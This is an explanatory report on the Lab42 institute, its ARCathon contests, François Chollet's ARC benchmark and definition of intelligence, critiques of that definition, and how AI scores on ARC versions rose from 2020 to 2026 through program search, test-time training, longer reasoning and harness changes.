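# Lab42 and the ARC test as a measure of progress toward general intelligence

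## What Lab42 was and why it chose ARC

Lab42 is an artificial intelligence research institute in Davos, Switzerland. It opened on 1 July 2022 to build human-level AI. The Mindfire Foundation, a Swiss non-profit, runs the institute. Pascal Kaufmann, a neuroscientist and technology entrepreneur, founded both, and Rolf Pfister, a German researcher, leads the scientific work.

Much of Lab42's public work centred on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles on coloured grids that François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published in 2019. Chollet designed ARC to measure how well a program handles unfamiliar tasks, which he regards as the mark of intelligence, whereas most AI benchmarks measure how well a program performs one kind of task. Lab42 ran two international contests on ARC, the ARCathons of 2022 and 2023, and treated the scores as a measure of progress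 toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with a person's breadth of ability.

The Mindfire foundation dates from 2017, before Lab42 existed. In May 2018 it brought specialists from around the world to Davos for a gathering that, according to Mindfire's *AI for science*, led to the idea of Lab42. The foundation's connection with Chollet also predates Lab42's opening. Mindfire's *Global Swiss AI Award* lists him as the 2021 winner of the foundation's annual prize.

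Lab42 had a small staff for its ambitions. Swissinfo's *A ‘neutral’ hub for artificial intelligence in the Swiss Alps* described a dozen researchers working in a villa in the centre of Davos in early 2023. Their money came from Swiss cantons, the municipality, a motor manufacturer, two banks and private donors whom Kaufmann would not name. An undated profile, Academia Raetica's *Lab42*, puts the staff at seven. Yet Mindfire promised on its home page that Lab42 would be the largest AI lab in the world, and Kaufmann told Swissinfo that a real breakthrough would take hundreds of thousands of scientists working together. An institute of Lab42's size could not hire that many people, but it could run a contest if it had an unsolved problem that newcomers could understand in a minute and a computer could mark.

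### An ARC task, worked through

Pfister and his colleague Hansueli Jud later described the format in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Each task consists of a few example pairs and one or more test pairs. A pair is an input grid and an output grid, each one to thirty cells high and wide, and each cell has one of ten colours. One rule, different for every task, turns every input into its output. The solver sees the example pairs in full, works out the rule, and applies it to each test input.

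Lab42's own illustration comes from Swico's *Echtzeit-Daten als Grundlage einer neuen künstlichen Intelligenz*, an article of 13 September 2022 in which a Swiss trade association presented the institute and its contest. The rule is to fill with yellow the areas that green encloses. On a small grid, with G for green, Y for yellow and a dot for black, it works like this:

```
Input              Output

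. . G . . . .      . . G . . . .
. G . G . . .      . G Y G . . .
. . G . . . .      . . G . . . .
. . . . G . G      . . . . G . G
. . . . G . G      . . . . G . G
. . . . G G G      . . . . G G G
```

A solver who sees only this pair has to guess why one cell turned yellow. The rule can't be to colour any black cell with green directly to its left and right, because the two inner cells of the U-shape at the lower right also have green on both sides and stay black. It could be to colour any black cell with green on all four sides, which fits this pair. A second example, in which a green ring surrounds two neighbouring black cells and both turn yellow, would exclude that rule, because each of those cells has a black neighbour. A rule that colours any black cell enclosed by green fits both examples, and the solver can apply it to a test grid with rings of any size.

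Swico's article also printed a program for the rule. The program adds a black border around the grid, then starts in one corner and spreads up, down, left and right through black cells. The cells it reaches are not enclosed. Any other cell that isn't green must be enclosed, so the program turns it yellow. On the grid above, the spread enters the U from the top but cannot get into the diamond, because it never moves diagonally. Lab42 showed the code to make the point that a rule a person can state in one sentence takes dozens of lines to program, and that writing such programs by hand, whether for one task or hundreds, hardly raises the success rate on new tasks.

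A single wrong cell in the test output fails the task. Chollet divided the 1,000 tasks into 400 for training, 400 for evaluation and 200 that he kept private. Lab42's *What is ARC?*, a page written with him in 2023, describes the training tasks as generally easier. The private tasks form two sets of 100. Contest organisers have scored entries on one set since 2020, with each solved task worth one percentage point, and had not used the other as of January 2025. In 2024 the organisers added 100 new "semi-private" tasks for commercial models. These models run on their makers' servers, so nobody can guarantee that the tasks stay secret.

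### The reasoning behind the contests

A non-profit's "theory of change" is the chain of steps leading from its activity to the result it hopes for. This report applies the term to Lab42's reasoning, but Lab42 and Mindfire did not use it in their announcements. They made the argument piecemeal over about eight months. Its steps, in order, are as follows.

1. Current AI has skill without intelligence. When Lab42 (2022) announced its opening on 25 May 2022, Kaufmann said that existing systems could beat people at chess and at any other rule-based task but failed in completely new situations. Chollet said in the same release that AI models could solve tasks perfectly without showing intelligence.

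2. Progress therefore needs a test that data cannot buy. Chollet's statement of May 2022 went on to call for new yardsticks, without which the field could not advance at all. The point about data came in the Swico article of 13 September 2022, which set Lab42's interest in "small data", abstraction and creativity against methods that consume enormous quantities of examples and electricity.

3. ARC is such a test. The September article presented it as an IQ test for algorithms, one that most people pass easily and the best programs fail. Mindfire later wrote, on an undated page, that ARC "covers well the concept of intelligence", and quoted Chollet's formal definition, which equates intelligence with efficiency in acquiring new skills.

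4. An open contest will draw in outsiders with new ideas. In September 2022 Kaufmann said that creative problem-solvers from different disciplines, with no fixed approach, had the best chance. Lab42 invited teams of two to five and offered programmers to any team with a promising idea and nobody to code it.

5. A program that matches people on ARC will bring a breakthrough for science and society. Daniela Suter of Mindfire made this claim on 31 January 2023 in Davoser Zeitung's *Lab42* (2023), an article that called ARC a measure of "an important part of human-like intelligence".

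The argument for ARC depends mostly on the claim that a system cannot get a good score just by training on more data, which Lab42 made without qualification in September 2022. It said that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on examples, did not suit ARC because it usually requires millions of training examples, while an ARC task supplies only a few. According to the Swico article, the algorithms of the time also needed their training data to have something in common with the problems they had to solve, and with ARC there was nothing in common. Kaufmann added that the usual deep-learning and machine-learning approaches had demonstrably failed on the challenge.

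Kaufmann's remark was a fair report of the contests up to then. The best entry in the first public contest, in 2020, had searched through combinations of hand-written operations, and the record two years later was 29%. But past failures did not prove that a method would always fail, and the reasons given for expecting this had gaps. The figure of "millions" did not rule out that a network could learn most of what it needs elsewhere and then adapt to a new puzzle from three or four examples. The claim that ARC tasks share nothing with training data was too strong, since Chollet and Lab42 acknowledged in *What is ARC?* that some types of task, such as filling the gap in a patterned grid, occurred more than once, occasionally in different parts of the dataset. The Swico article's claim that all known algorithms failed at tasks as simple as the green and yellow one is also hard to reconcile with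 a program that solved 29 of 100 hidden tasks.

Lab42 set a target of at least 42% for the first ARCathon. It also planned to have the public write thousands of new tasks by the end of 2022. Benjamin Grewe, a professor of neuroinformatics in Zurich who had supported Lab42 at its launch, spoke of a set of about 5,000 that he was preparing with Chollet, as Laukenmann reported in *An der ETH entwickeln sie eine Maschine, die tickt wie wir* (2022). This plan sat awkwardly with the rest of the argument. If a shortage of examples is what defeats deep learning, a stock of thousands goes some way to relieving the shortage. Chollet and Lab42 had at least a partial answer: the new collection, which they called ARC 2, was to use no type of task more than once. (It is not the same thing as ARC-AGI-2, the harder set that appeared in 2025.)

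Outsiders did respond to the call. ARC Prize, the organisation that later took over the contests, counts 118 teams from 47 countries in 2022 and more than 265 teams from 65 countries in 2023. Michael Hodel, a student at ETH Zurich, won the first ARCathon, a Davos software company came second and a Danish app developer third. Lab42 also ran an essay contest on the principles of intelligence, open to people from fields with no direct link to AI, and a music student took third place. However, the new participants did not immediately bring new methods. Lab42 and Hodel raised the record to just over 30% in January 2023 by combining existing solutions, as Suter wrote.

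The weakest part of Lab42's argument is the claim that solving ARC would bring a breakthrough. According to Suter, algorithms can achieve a real breakthrough "only when" one of them solves ARC as well as a human. Read strictly, this makes a human-level score necessary for a breakthrough, without claiming that it is sufficient. Grewe went further in November 2022, when he told Laukenmann that a solution to ARC would carry over one to one to autonomous cars, drones and robot navigation. His only support for this was the idea that all these problems have abstraction in common. Lab42 was also vague about the level a program had to match. It put human performance at 80 to 100% for most people in September 2022, at 85% on average in January 2023 and at 80% on average in February 2024, while the planned contest on ARC 2 was to run until a program passed 90%.

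By early 2024 Pfister was making a more modest claim. *How do we teach AI to think?* (2024), a Davoser Zeitung article he co-wrote, calls success on ARC "another step" toward human-level AI. He suggested testing whether a machine had reached that level with everyday jobs such as brewing coffee. He thought AI lacked a connection to the physical world and imagined a curious robot that would learn like a small child. He wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would arrive, but that it might be possible in ten to twenty years. On this view, ARC tests one ingredient of general intelligence, and a perfect score would not be enough to show that a machine had reached human level.

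Lab42 also had a strategic motive. Kaufmann said in the Swico article that Switzerland trailed the large technology countries, and companies such as Meta, Alphabet and Tencent, in the availability and volume of data. That puts a small country far behind if progress depends on data, but a good team in Davos has a chance if it depends on ideas, and ARC is a suitable test because it gives only a handful of examples per task. Kaufmann did not spell out that inference, but he came close when he said that reaching 42% would be an important leap forward for Switzerland in the global race. A few months later he told Swissinfo that once the principle of intelligence was known, Europe could compete with China and the United States, which in his view mostly refined deep learning and brute force.

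Kaufmann also had an argument for his doubts about data. In an undated interview that Mindfire published, he said that a computer needed up to 300 million images to recognise a cat reliably, whereas a child needed to see one cat once. The contrast is real, but it leaves out everything the child has seen before seeing the cat. Lab42 was not a neutral judge of whether data and scale would fail, because it had an interest in the answer, though that does not make its answer wrong.

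### The handover to ARC Prize

Funding for ARC contests grew quickly. The first public contest, in 2020, offered $20,000, and each ARCathon offered $100,000, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced a later version of the test. On 11 June 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize with more than $1 million and took over the annual contest. Lab42 helped with the move, and in autumn 2024 the ARC Prize home page still named it as a presenter. The page's slogan, "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed," restated the argument Lab42 had made in 2022.

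In its announcement of the first year's results, ARC Prize (2024) described the ARCathons as a collaboration between Chollet and Lab42 and thanked the institute's staff for a smooth transition. The technical report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), credits Kaufmann, Pfister, Jud and Oliver Schmid with help on ARC-AGI-2.

Lab42 continued without the contests. By January 2025, Pfister and Jud were calling for a different benchmark. DIZH's *ZHAW digital in Davos* shows Kaufmann on a Davos panel a year later, still as head of both Mindfire and Lab42. In December 2025, Pfister wrote in the Davoser Zeitung (2025) that intelligence is the ability to master new and unknown problems, as opposed to solving familiar ones with existing knowledge. The same idea had drawn Lab42 to Chollet's test, but the article did not mention ARC.

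## How Chollet defines intelligence and what ARC captures of it

Lab42's claims about skill, data and ARC come from *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 64-page paper that Chollet published in 2019. In it, Chollet argues that AI researchers measure skill when they mean to measure intelligence. He then proposes a formal definition of intelligence and presents ARC as a first test built to fit it.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

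Chollet starts from two views of intelligence that he sees behind most AI research. The first is that the mind is a collection of special-purpose abilities, such as seeing, speaking and planning, and that a machine becomes more intelligent as its builders add more of them. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, held a version of this view. The second is that intelligence is a general ability to learn from experience whatever skills the environment demands. John Locke's picture of the mind as a blank slate is an early version, and Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to build a childlike machine and educate it is a later one. Chollet rejects both views in their pure form, because people have some knowledge from birth and do not learn everything equally well. But he agrees with the second view that intelligence lies in acquiring skills, and he treats the skills themselves as its product.

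Benchmarks that test a single skill fit the view of the mind as a collection of skills. Chollet objects that developers can "buy" such a skill with prior knowledge or training data.

Chess shows how prior knowledge can produce skill without general intelligence. Hackett's essay *The biggest mistake in AI research* quotes three AI pioneers who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual effort. In people, skill at chess is reasonable evidence of general ability, because evolution did not prepare anyone for chess and a good player must have learned it with abilities that have other uses. But a programmer who knows in advance that the task is chess can write in a search procedure and rules for judging positions. The resulting program may beat everyone and still be useless for anything else, because the general ability was the programmer's.

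Data can have the same effect. A program that stores every situation it has met, together with the right response, will perform perfectly on familiar situations but fail at the first one it hasn't stored. Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which had practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It beat top players, but once the public could play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to win.

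A benchmark score alone is therefore weak evidence of intelligence. Two programs with the same score may have needed very different amounts of knowledge and practice to get it, and Chollet argues that a measure of intelligence should capture this difference.

### The formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skill across a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, what it experienced and how hard the tasks were to generalise to. In section II.2.1 he turns this into a formula. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

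```
I = average over T of
      [ w(T) × θ(T) × sum over C of ( p(C) × GD(T,C) / (P(T) + E(T,C)) ) ]
```

- T is a task. The average runs over the scope, which is the set of tasks on which one wants to compare systems. Chollet recommends a scope close to what people can do, since no system can be good at every conceivable task.
- θ(T) is the skill threshold, the level of performance on the task that counts as good enough.
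- w(T) is the task weight. It expresses how much the person making the comparison values skill at this task, and it puts tasks with different scoring scales on a common footing.
- C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback that the system meets in training, and p(C) is the probability of that sequence. The formula thus averages over the ways training might go. Only curricula that bring the system up to the threshold count, so a system that gets there half the time receives less credit.
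- GD(T,C) is the generalisation difficulty, the share of a solution that the training material does not supply. It is close to 0 if the best program for the training situations also works in the test, and 1 if that program is no help at all.
- P(T) stands for priors, the share of a solution that the system already contains before training.
- E(T,C) stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during training, again relative to the length of a solution.

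Suppose two systems, A and B, reach the same skill on a single task. The generalisation difficulty is 0.6 and both have priors of 0.1. A needs experience of 0.1 to reach the threshold, and B needs 1.1. Leaving aside the weight and the threshold, which are the same for both, the fractions are:

```
A:  0.6 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 3
B:  0.6 / (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5
```

A and B would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark, but by Chollet's measure A is six times as intelligent as B on this task. B's experience can exceed 1 because the formula adds up the relevant information at every step of training, and a slow learner may need to see the same information several times.

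For simplicity, the example uses a difficulty of 0.6 for both systems. In the full formula, difficulty depends on the curriculum, and B's longer training would normally leave less for B to work out alone. If this lowered B's difficulty to 0.3, B's fraction would fall to 0.25.

The threshold in Chollet's formula answers an objection that *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) raises against defining intelligence as learning efficiency. Chen imagines a student who learns quickly up to 90% and then slows down, and another who starts slowly but is faster than the first beyond 90%. To determine which is more intelligent, Chollet's formula compares how much information each student needs to reach a stated threshold, so the answer may be different for 90% and 99%.

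Chen also objects that the definition seems to imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up, since many studies find that children learn better than adults. This objection is harder to answer. Anyone who adopts Chollet's definition has to accept that it covers less than the everyday word "intelligence" does.

The formula also leaves out computing time and energy, which Chollet mentions only as possible additions. It would not penalize a program for trying a billion candidates to find a rule, provided that the program started with little knowledge and saw few examples.

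### Why nobody can calculate it

Chollet defines difficulty, priors and experience in terms of algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. If the shortest solution to a task is 100 characters long, and someone who already has the best training solution still needs 60 more characters, the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. If the system's initial state would save 10 of the 100 characters, its priors are 0.1.

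No program can compute these lengths in general. If one could, somebody could write a thousand-character program that goes through all possible strings in order and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a million. This is a contradiction, because by definition no program under a million characters can produce that string. Finding a short program sets an upper limit on a string's complexity, but there is no general way to prove that a shorter one does not exist. The logician Gurevich (2024) adds in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of the true values.

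Gurevich also objects that the measure depends on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator, which theorists usually ignore. But Chollet's generalisation difficulty is a ratio, and adding a constant to both its terms can change it greatly. Gurevich takes a task with a difficulty of 1/100 and moves to a language in which every program is a million units longer. The ratio becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost exactly 1, so a task that required hardly any generalisation now appears to require nearly the maximum.

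Such a language is contrived, but the problem also arises in realistic cases when solutions are short. Solving Lab42's puzzle about filling enclosed areas takes dozens of lines in an ordinary programming language, but one line in a language with a built-in command for it.

The best reply, which Gurevich largely accepts, is to fix one language with as little built-in knowledge as possible and to treat the mathematics as motivation. He doesn't think Chollet's approach depends on the formalism. He finds it hard to dispute that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence, but he doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

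Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist whom Gurevich consulted, asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Chollet can answer that he never claimed his definition was the only correct one, only that it is useful for building and comparing machines. (Pfister and Jud of Lab42 later proposed a different definition.) But if the formula is only motivation, it assigns no number to any actual system, and its usefulness for comparing machines depends on how well a practical test follows the idea behind it.

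### How ARC stands in for the formula

Chollet works around the problem by controlling the quantities he cannot measure. If all solvers start from the same priors, get the same small amount of experience and face tasks that require real generalisation, then differences in skill should reflect differences in intelligence. He designed ARC to approximate these conditions.

Chollet controlled for experience by giving every solver the same few example pairs for each task. He also tried to choose tasks for which developers could not easily generate more examples.

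Chollet gave each ARC task its own rule and kept the final test tasks hidden to keep the generalisation difficulty high. A developer who has seen a task can build the answer into the program, even if the program itself has never seen the task. Chollet therefore asks for "developer-aware generalization", the ability to handle tasks that neither the system nor its developer has encountered.

To control priors, he restricted the tasks to core knowledge, the basic notions that people have at birth or acquire very early with little teaching. The idea comes from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Chollet lists four groups of such notions in ARC:

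- Objects: coloured cells that touch form one thing, which persists when something else partly covers it and can affect another thing by contact.
- Goals: some grids look like the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line finding its way to a target.
- Numbers: a solver may have to count, compare or sort small quantities.
- Geometry and topology: these include symmetry, rotation, scaling and the difference between inside and outside.

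Solving Lab42's puzzle requires notions of this kind but no vocabulary or schooling. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains the restriction with the example of a test in written English, which would disadvantage any machine not trained on large amounts of text and any person who did not know the language. ARC Prize argues that if developers give a system knowledge about a task that people lack, the score measures the developers' cleverness.

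### What an ARC score leaves out

These controls limit what a task supplies to the solver, but not the solver's priors or earlier training. An ARC score is the share of tasks solved, so it does not account for either. A child who has never seen a grid puzzle and a neural network that has practised on a million artificial ones will receive the same score if each solves half the tasks. In Chollet's formula, the network's practice would increase the denominator and so lower its result.

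Whether this gap matters depends on how much preparation helps with unseen tasks, and Hackett argues that it helps a good deal. Chollet's description of ARC gave developers enough information to imagine what the hidden tasks might look like and make their own versions. A developer who uses a language model also benefits from what the model has learned about visual puzzles and IQ tests, which makes it much harder to call a task "unknown to the developer".

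Hackett thinks the difficulty is unavoidable, because engineers cannot work toward a test they know nothing about, and any test they can prepare for allows unintelligent solutions. This does not make every such test worthless, since someone may guess a puzzle's general type but not its rule. But it does mean that a score is weaker evidence the more engineers have prepared for the test.

The leaderboard for the 2025 contest recorded only skill, and limits on computing resources rewarded efficiency only indirectly. A team called the ARChitects came second with 16.5%. The winners, a pair from the chipmaker Nvidia, modified the ARChitects' system, trained it on more and better artificial puzzles, and reached 24%. Hackett infers that the winning system was almost certainly less efficient overall, and that the contest therefore rewarded a step backward by Chollet's definition. This is plausible,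 but nobody can confirm it because the score does not measure efficiency.

Commentators easily confuse Chollet's definition with the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, gives Chollet's its highest mark for testability because a concrete benchmark exists. It also describes the comparison with people as one of data efficiency. The benchmark is concrete, but the percentage of puzzles solved does not measure data efficiency, and having a benchmark does not make the definition itself easier to apply.

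ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans, and calls ARC-AGI the only AI benchmark that measures progress toward general intelligence. Yet *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expresses the hope that the third version will allow a formal comparison of human and machine learning efficiency "for the first time". If so, the two earlier versions, including the one that Lab42 used, did not measure the learning efficiency by which ARC Prize defines AGI.

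Chollet has been more careful about the original test. In a later remark that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, he called it the most basic possible assessment of fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. In his view, failing it shows a near-total inability to adapt, while passing it shows that a system has some fluid intelligence but reveals "rather little" about how much.

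### The weaknesses Chollet listed

Chollet acknowledged several of these problems when he published the test. In section III.2 of the 2019 paper he writes that ARC does not quantify generalisation. Nobody had measured how difficult each task was, or how far the test tasks differed from the training tasks. He proposed to estimate difficulty from the performance of many human test-takers and check whether the estimates agreed with an approximation of his formula; poor agreement would count against the formula.

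He also concedes that nobody had established ARC's validity, which in psychology means that a test score predicts performance outside the test. This is relevant to the criticism in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Defenders reply that the puzzles are diverse and easy for people, so failure must reveal a real gap. That argument is somewhat persuasive about failure, but it does much less to show what success means. Showing that would require the validity studies that Chollet said were missing.

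Chollet's third worry is that the collection is small and its concepts overlap, so developers might find shortcuts that solve tasks without intelligence. He wanted public contests partly because competitors would soon expose any shortcut. Lab42 later treated a rising contest score as progress toward AGI, but by Chollet's reasoning it could also mean that somebody had found a flaw in the test.

Psychologists have not settled exactly what knowledge is innate, and Chollet was unsure whether ARC's priors captured it correctly. If some tasks depend on knowledge that people learn from culture, comparing people with machines on ARC is less fair than it looks.

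Finally, Chollet calls the format too closed, because a solver has little chance to test a hypothesis, and too coarse, because marking is all or nothing. He suggested letting solvers request new inputs, propose answers and receive feedback until they could solve the task reliably. The score would be the amount of feedback they needed, which would come closer to his definition of intelligence.

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of 2026, goes some way in this direction. For each level of a game, its scoring divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the system needs, then squares the result. As *ARC-AGI-3* explains, a system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%. The score therefore reflects how much a system has to try out during the test, but not what it knew beforehand. A developer can make a system look like a quicker learner by training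 it on thousands of similar games.

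## What the scores from 2020 to 2026 show about scaling and memorisation

Lab42 claimed that deep learning did not suit ARC and that outsiders with new ideas stood a better chance. The contest results and the scores of commercial models test both claims.

### Program search

The first public contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The winner, who competed as "icecuber", solved about 20% of the private set by program search. In this method, a programmer writes operations by hand, such as rotating a grid, keeping the largest object or filling enclosed areas. The system combines these operations into short programs, runs each program on the example inputs and keeps any that produce the right outputs. It then applies one of those programs to the test input.

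Searching for a program is difficult because there are so many combinations. A list of 100 operations gives a million (100³) three-step programs and a trillion (100⁶) six-step programs. A computer that tries 10,000 programs a second would get through the million in under two minutes but would need more than three years for the trillion. Kaggle contestants in 2024 had 12 hours for 100 tasks, or about seven minutes per task.

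Better operations make programs shorter. If the list includes "fill enclosed areas", Lab42's green and yellow puzzle takes one step. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, most of the progress in the four years after the first contest came from improving these lists of operations, including a notable one by Michael Hodel, who won the 2022 ARCathon. That contest did not produce a new kind of solver, and a later combination of existing programs only just passed 30%.

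Existing programs could have scored much higher. *ARC Prize 2024* reports a combined score of 49% for all the 2020 entries, so brute force could solve nearly half of the private set two years before Lab42 opened. A team could therefore, in principle, have met Lab42's target of 42% without a new idea. In 2024, a single brute-force entry reached 40%.

Deep learning did as badly as Lab42 said. No deep-learning entry in the 2020 contest scored above 1%, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks.

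### Test-time training

Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman changed this in 2023, while Lab42 was running its second contest. Developers normally train a neural network and fix its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) before using it. Cole and Osman kept training the network during the test. *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) describes the method.

1. They start with a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text. They write each grid as rows of digits and train the model further on computer code, language exercises and artificial puzzles.
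2. When a new task arrives, the system sets aside one of the example pairs and treats it as a test. This makes a smaller puzzle with a known answer.
3. It makes many altered copies of the small puzzle by swapping colours, rotating or flipping the grids and changing the order of the examples.
4. It trains the model briefly on these copies, which adjusts the weights to this one task.
5. The adjusted model answers several altered versions of the real test input. The system reverses the alteration in each answer and picks the final grid by vote.

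Suppose Lab42's puzzle came with three example pairs. The system can set aside any one of them and put the other two in either order. It can turn or flip the grids in eight ways, counting the original position, and replace black, green and yellow with any three of the ten colours in 720 ways. That makes up to 3 × 2 × 8 × 720 = 34,560 practice puzzles without anyone writing a new example. In all of them, one colour fills the areas that another encloses, but the colours vary, so the model can't solve them by memorising that the answer is yellow.

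Cole and Osman report that voting raised accuracy on the private set 2.6-fold and that training on each task then tripled it. An early version of their method won the 2023 ARCathon. Sources give different scores for it because they count different things. Lists of past contests usually give 30%, the winning score in the ARCathon. *ARC Prize 2024* states that the pair's team, MindsAI, had reached 33% by the end of the 2023 competition, but its chart of record scores shows 34.3% as the last record before the 2024 contest. Counting solved tasks out of 100 would give a whole percentage, so the chart probably counts test grids, since some tasks have more than one.

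The gains in 2024 were much larger. MindsAI reached 55.5% during the contest, and Cole and Osman report 58% for their final version. MindsAI did not publish its code in time to qualify for a prize, so the ARChitects took first place with 53.5%, using their own form of test-time training.

Lab42's second open contest produced a new method, which gives some support to its belief in such contests. But the method was a form of deep learning, which Lab42 had ruled out. Lab42 was right that networks with fixed weights failed on ARC, though it wrongly assumed that all the examples a network needs must come from the task it is trying to solve. Cole and Osman got most of their network's examples from elsewhere and made the rest by altering the few that the task supplied.

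Examples from elsewhere also became plentiful. In 2024, researchers released a collection of 400,000 artificial tasks in the style of ARC. Hodel wrote a program that generates unlimited new versions of the 400 public training tasks, and he joined MindsAI for the 2024 contest. Chollet had tried to choose tasks for which developers could not easily generate new examples. The extra data did help raise scores, although none of it contained the rules of the hidden tasks.

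### Two kinds of scaling

"Scaling" can mean building a larger model and training it on more data, or letting a trained model compute for longer on each problem. Lab42's 2022 criticism was about the first kind, and on ARC it has held up fairly well. When *ARC Prize 2024* compared commercial models that had to answer directly, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private set and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14%. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* described the latest language models as still poor at the original test when they could not reason before answering.

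Longer computation, by contrast, raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43% with no change to the model's weights. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had the model write thousands of programs for each task, ran them on the examples and asked it to correct the most promising ones. This was program search again, except that a language model proposed likely programs, so the computer did not have to try every combination. Scores for such systems are hard to interpret without knowing their budgets. The leaderboard on which Greenblatt competed allowed $10,000 in fees, whereas a contest entry could use computing worth about $10. *ARC Prize 2024* estimates that his approach would reach 85% with about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 tasks.

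In December 2024, ARC Prize announced results for o3, an OpenAI model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It scored 75.7% on the semi-private set at an estimated $20 a task. A second run with 172 times as much computation scored 87.5%, above the human average of 85% that Lab42 had given in the Davoser Zeitung in 2023. ARC Prize later raised its cost estimates roughly tenfold, to about $200 a task for the first run and more than $30,000 for the second.

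Both o3 runs used the same model, so the 12-point difference between them can be attributed to the second run's using 172 times as much computing. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to interpret because o3 computed for longer, but OpenAI had also trained it to reason and had included part of ARC's public training set in its training data.

ARC-AGI-2, the harder set released in March 2025, brought scores back down for a while. ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a task. Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% by having it check and revise its answers repeatedly, which raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 a task. *ARC Prize 2025* adds that such loops help only if the underlying model already knows enough about the kind of problem. If so, the two kinds of scaling depend on each other, and Lab42's choice between data and ideas was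 too stark, because the idea of repeated checking worked on models that had learned from a great deal of data.

### The record in late 2026

By November 2026 the leading models had nearly perfect scores on all three versions. The table combines the figures above with those in ARC Prize's *Results*. Apart from GPT-4o and o3, it shows only models from the last year or so.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
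|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o, answering directly | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3, larger budget | 87.5% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
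| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The original test no longer separates the best models, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have several that scored exactly 98.5%. Scores on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 still differ widely among the others. Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the two sets of grid puzzles but 2.55% on the games.

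The jump in the last column from 7.78% to 99.95% within two months is partly due to the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may do. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes of its own choosing. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 scored so poorly with it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and brief notes but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

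OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that raised a model's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other condensed long conversations so that they weren't cut off. With both enabled, the model produced only a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for Astra, the main version of GPT-6, under both arrangements. With the standard harness and maximum reasoning, Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000. With a "provider adapter" that preserves reasoning and condenses conversations, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. Medium reasoning under the standard harness cost more, at $48,000, and scored only 38.6%, because Astra needed more moves to finish a game. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Constantin (2026) points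 out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning was set to "none".

Constantin also notes that news coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between GPT-5.6's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, both with the standard harness. That is still an eightfold rise in two months, so the harness explains only part of the improvement.

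The choice of harness can change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter but 70.3% with the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 97.5% to 49.8%.

Both arrangements are defensible. A common harness treats all models alike, but a model that loses its plans after every move has a handicap that human players, who remember their plans, did not have. OpenAI's two settings contain no knowledge about the games, so it is easier to count their effect as the model's own ability.

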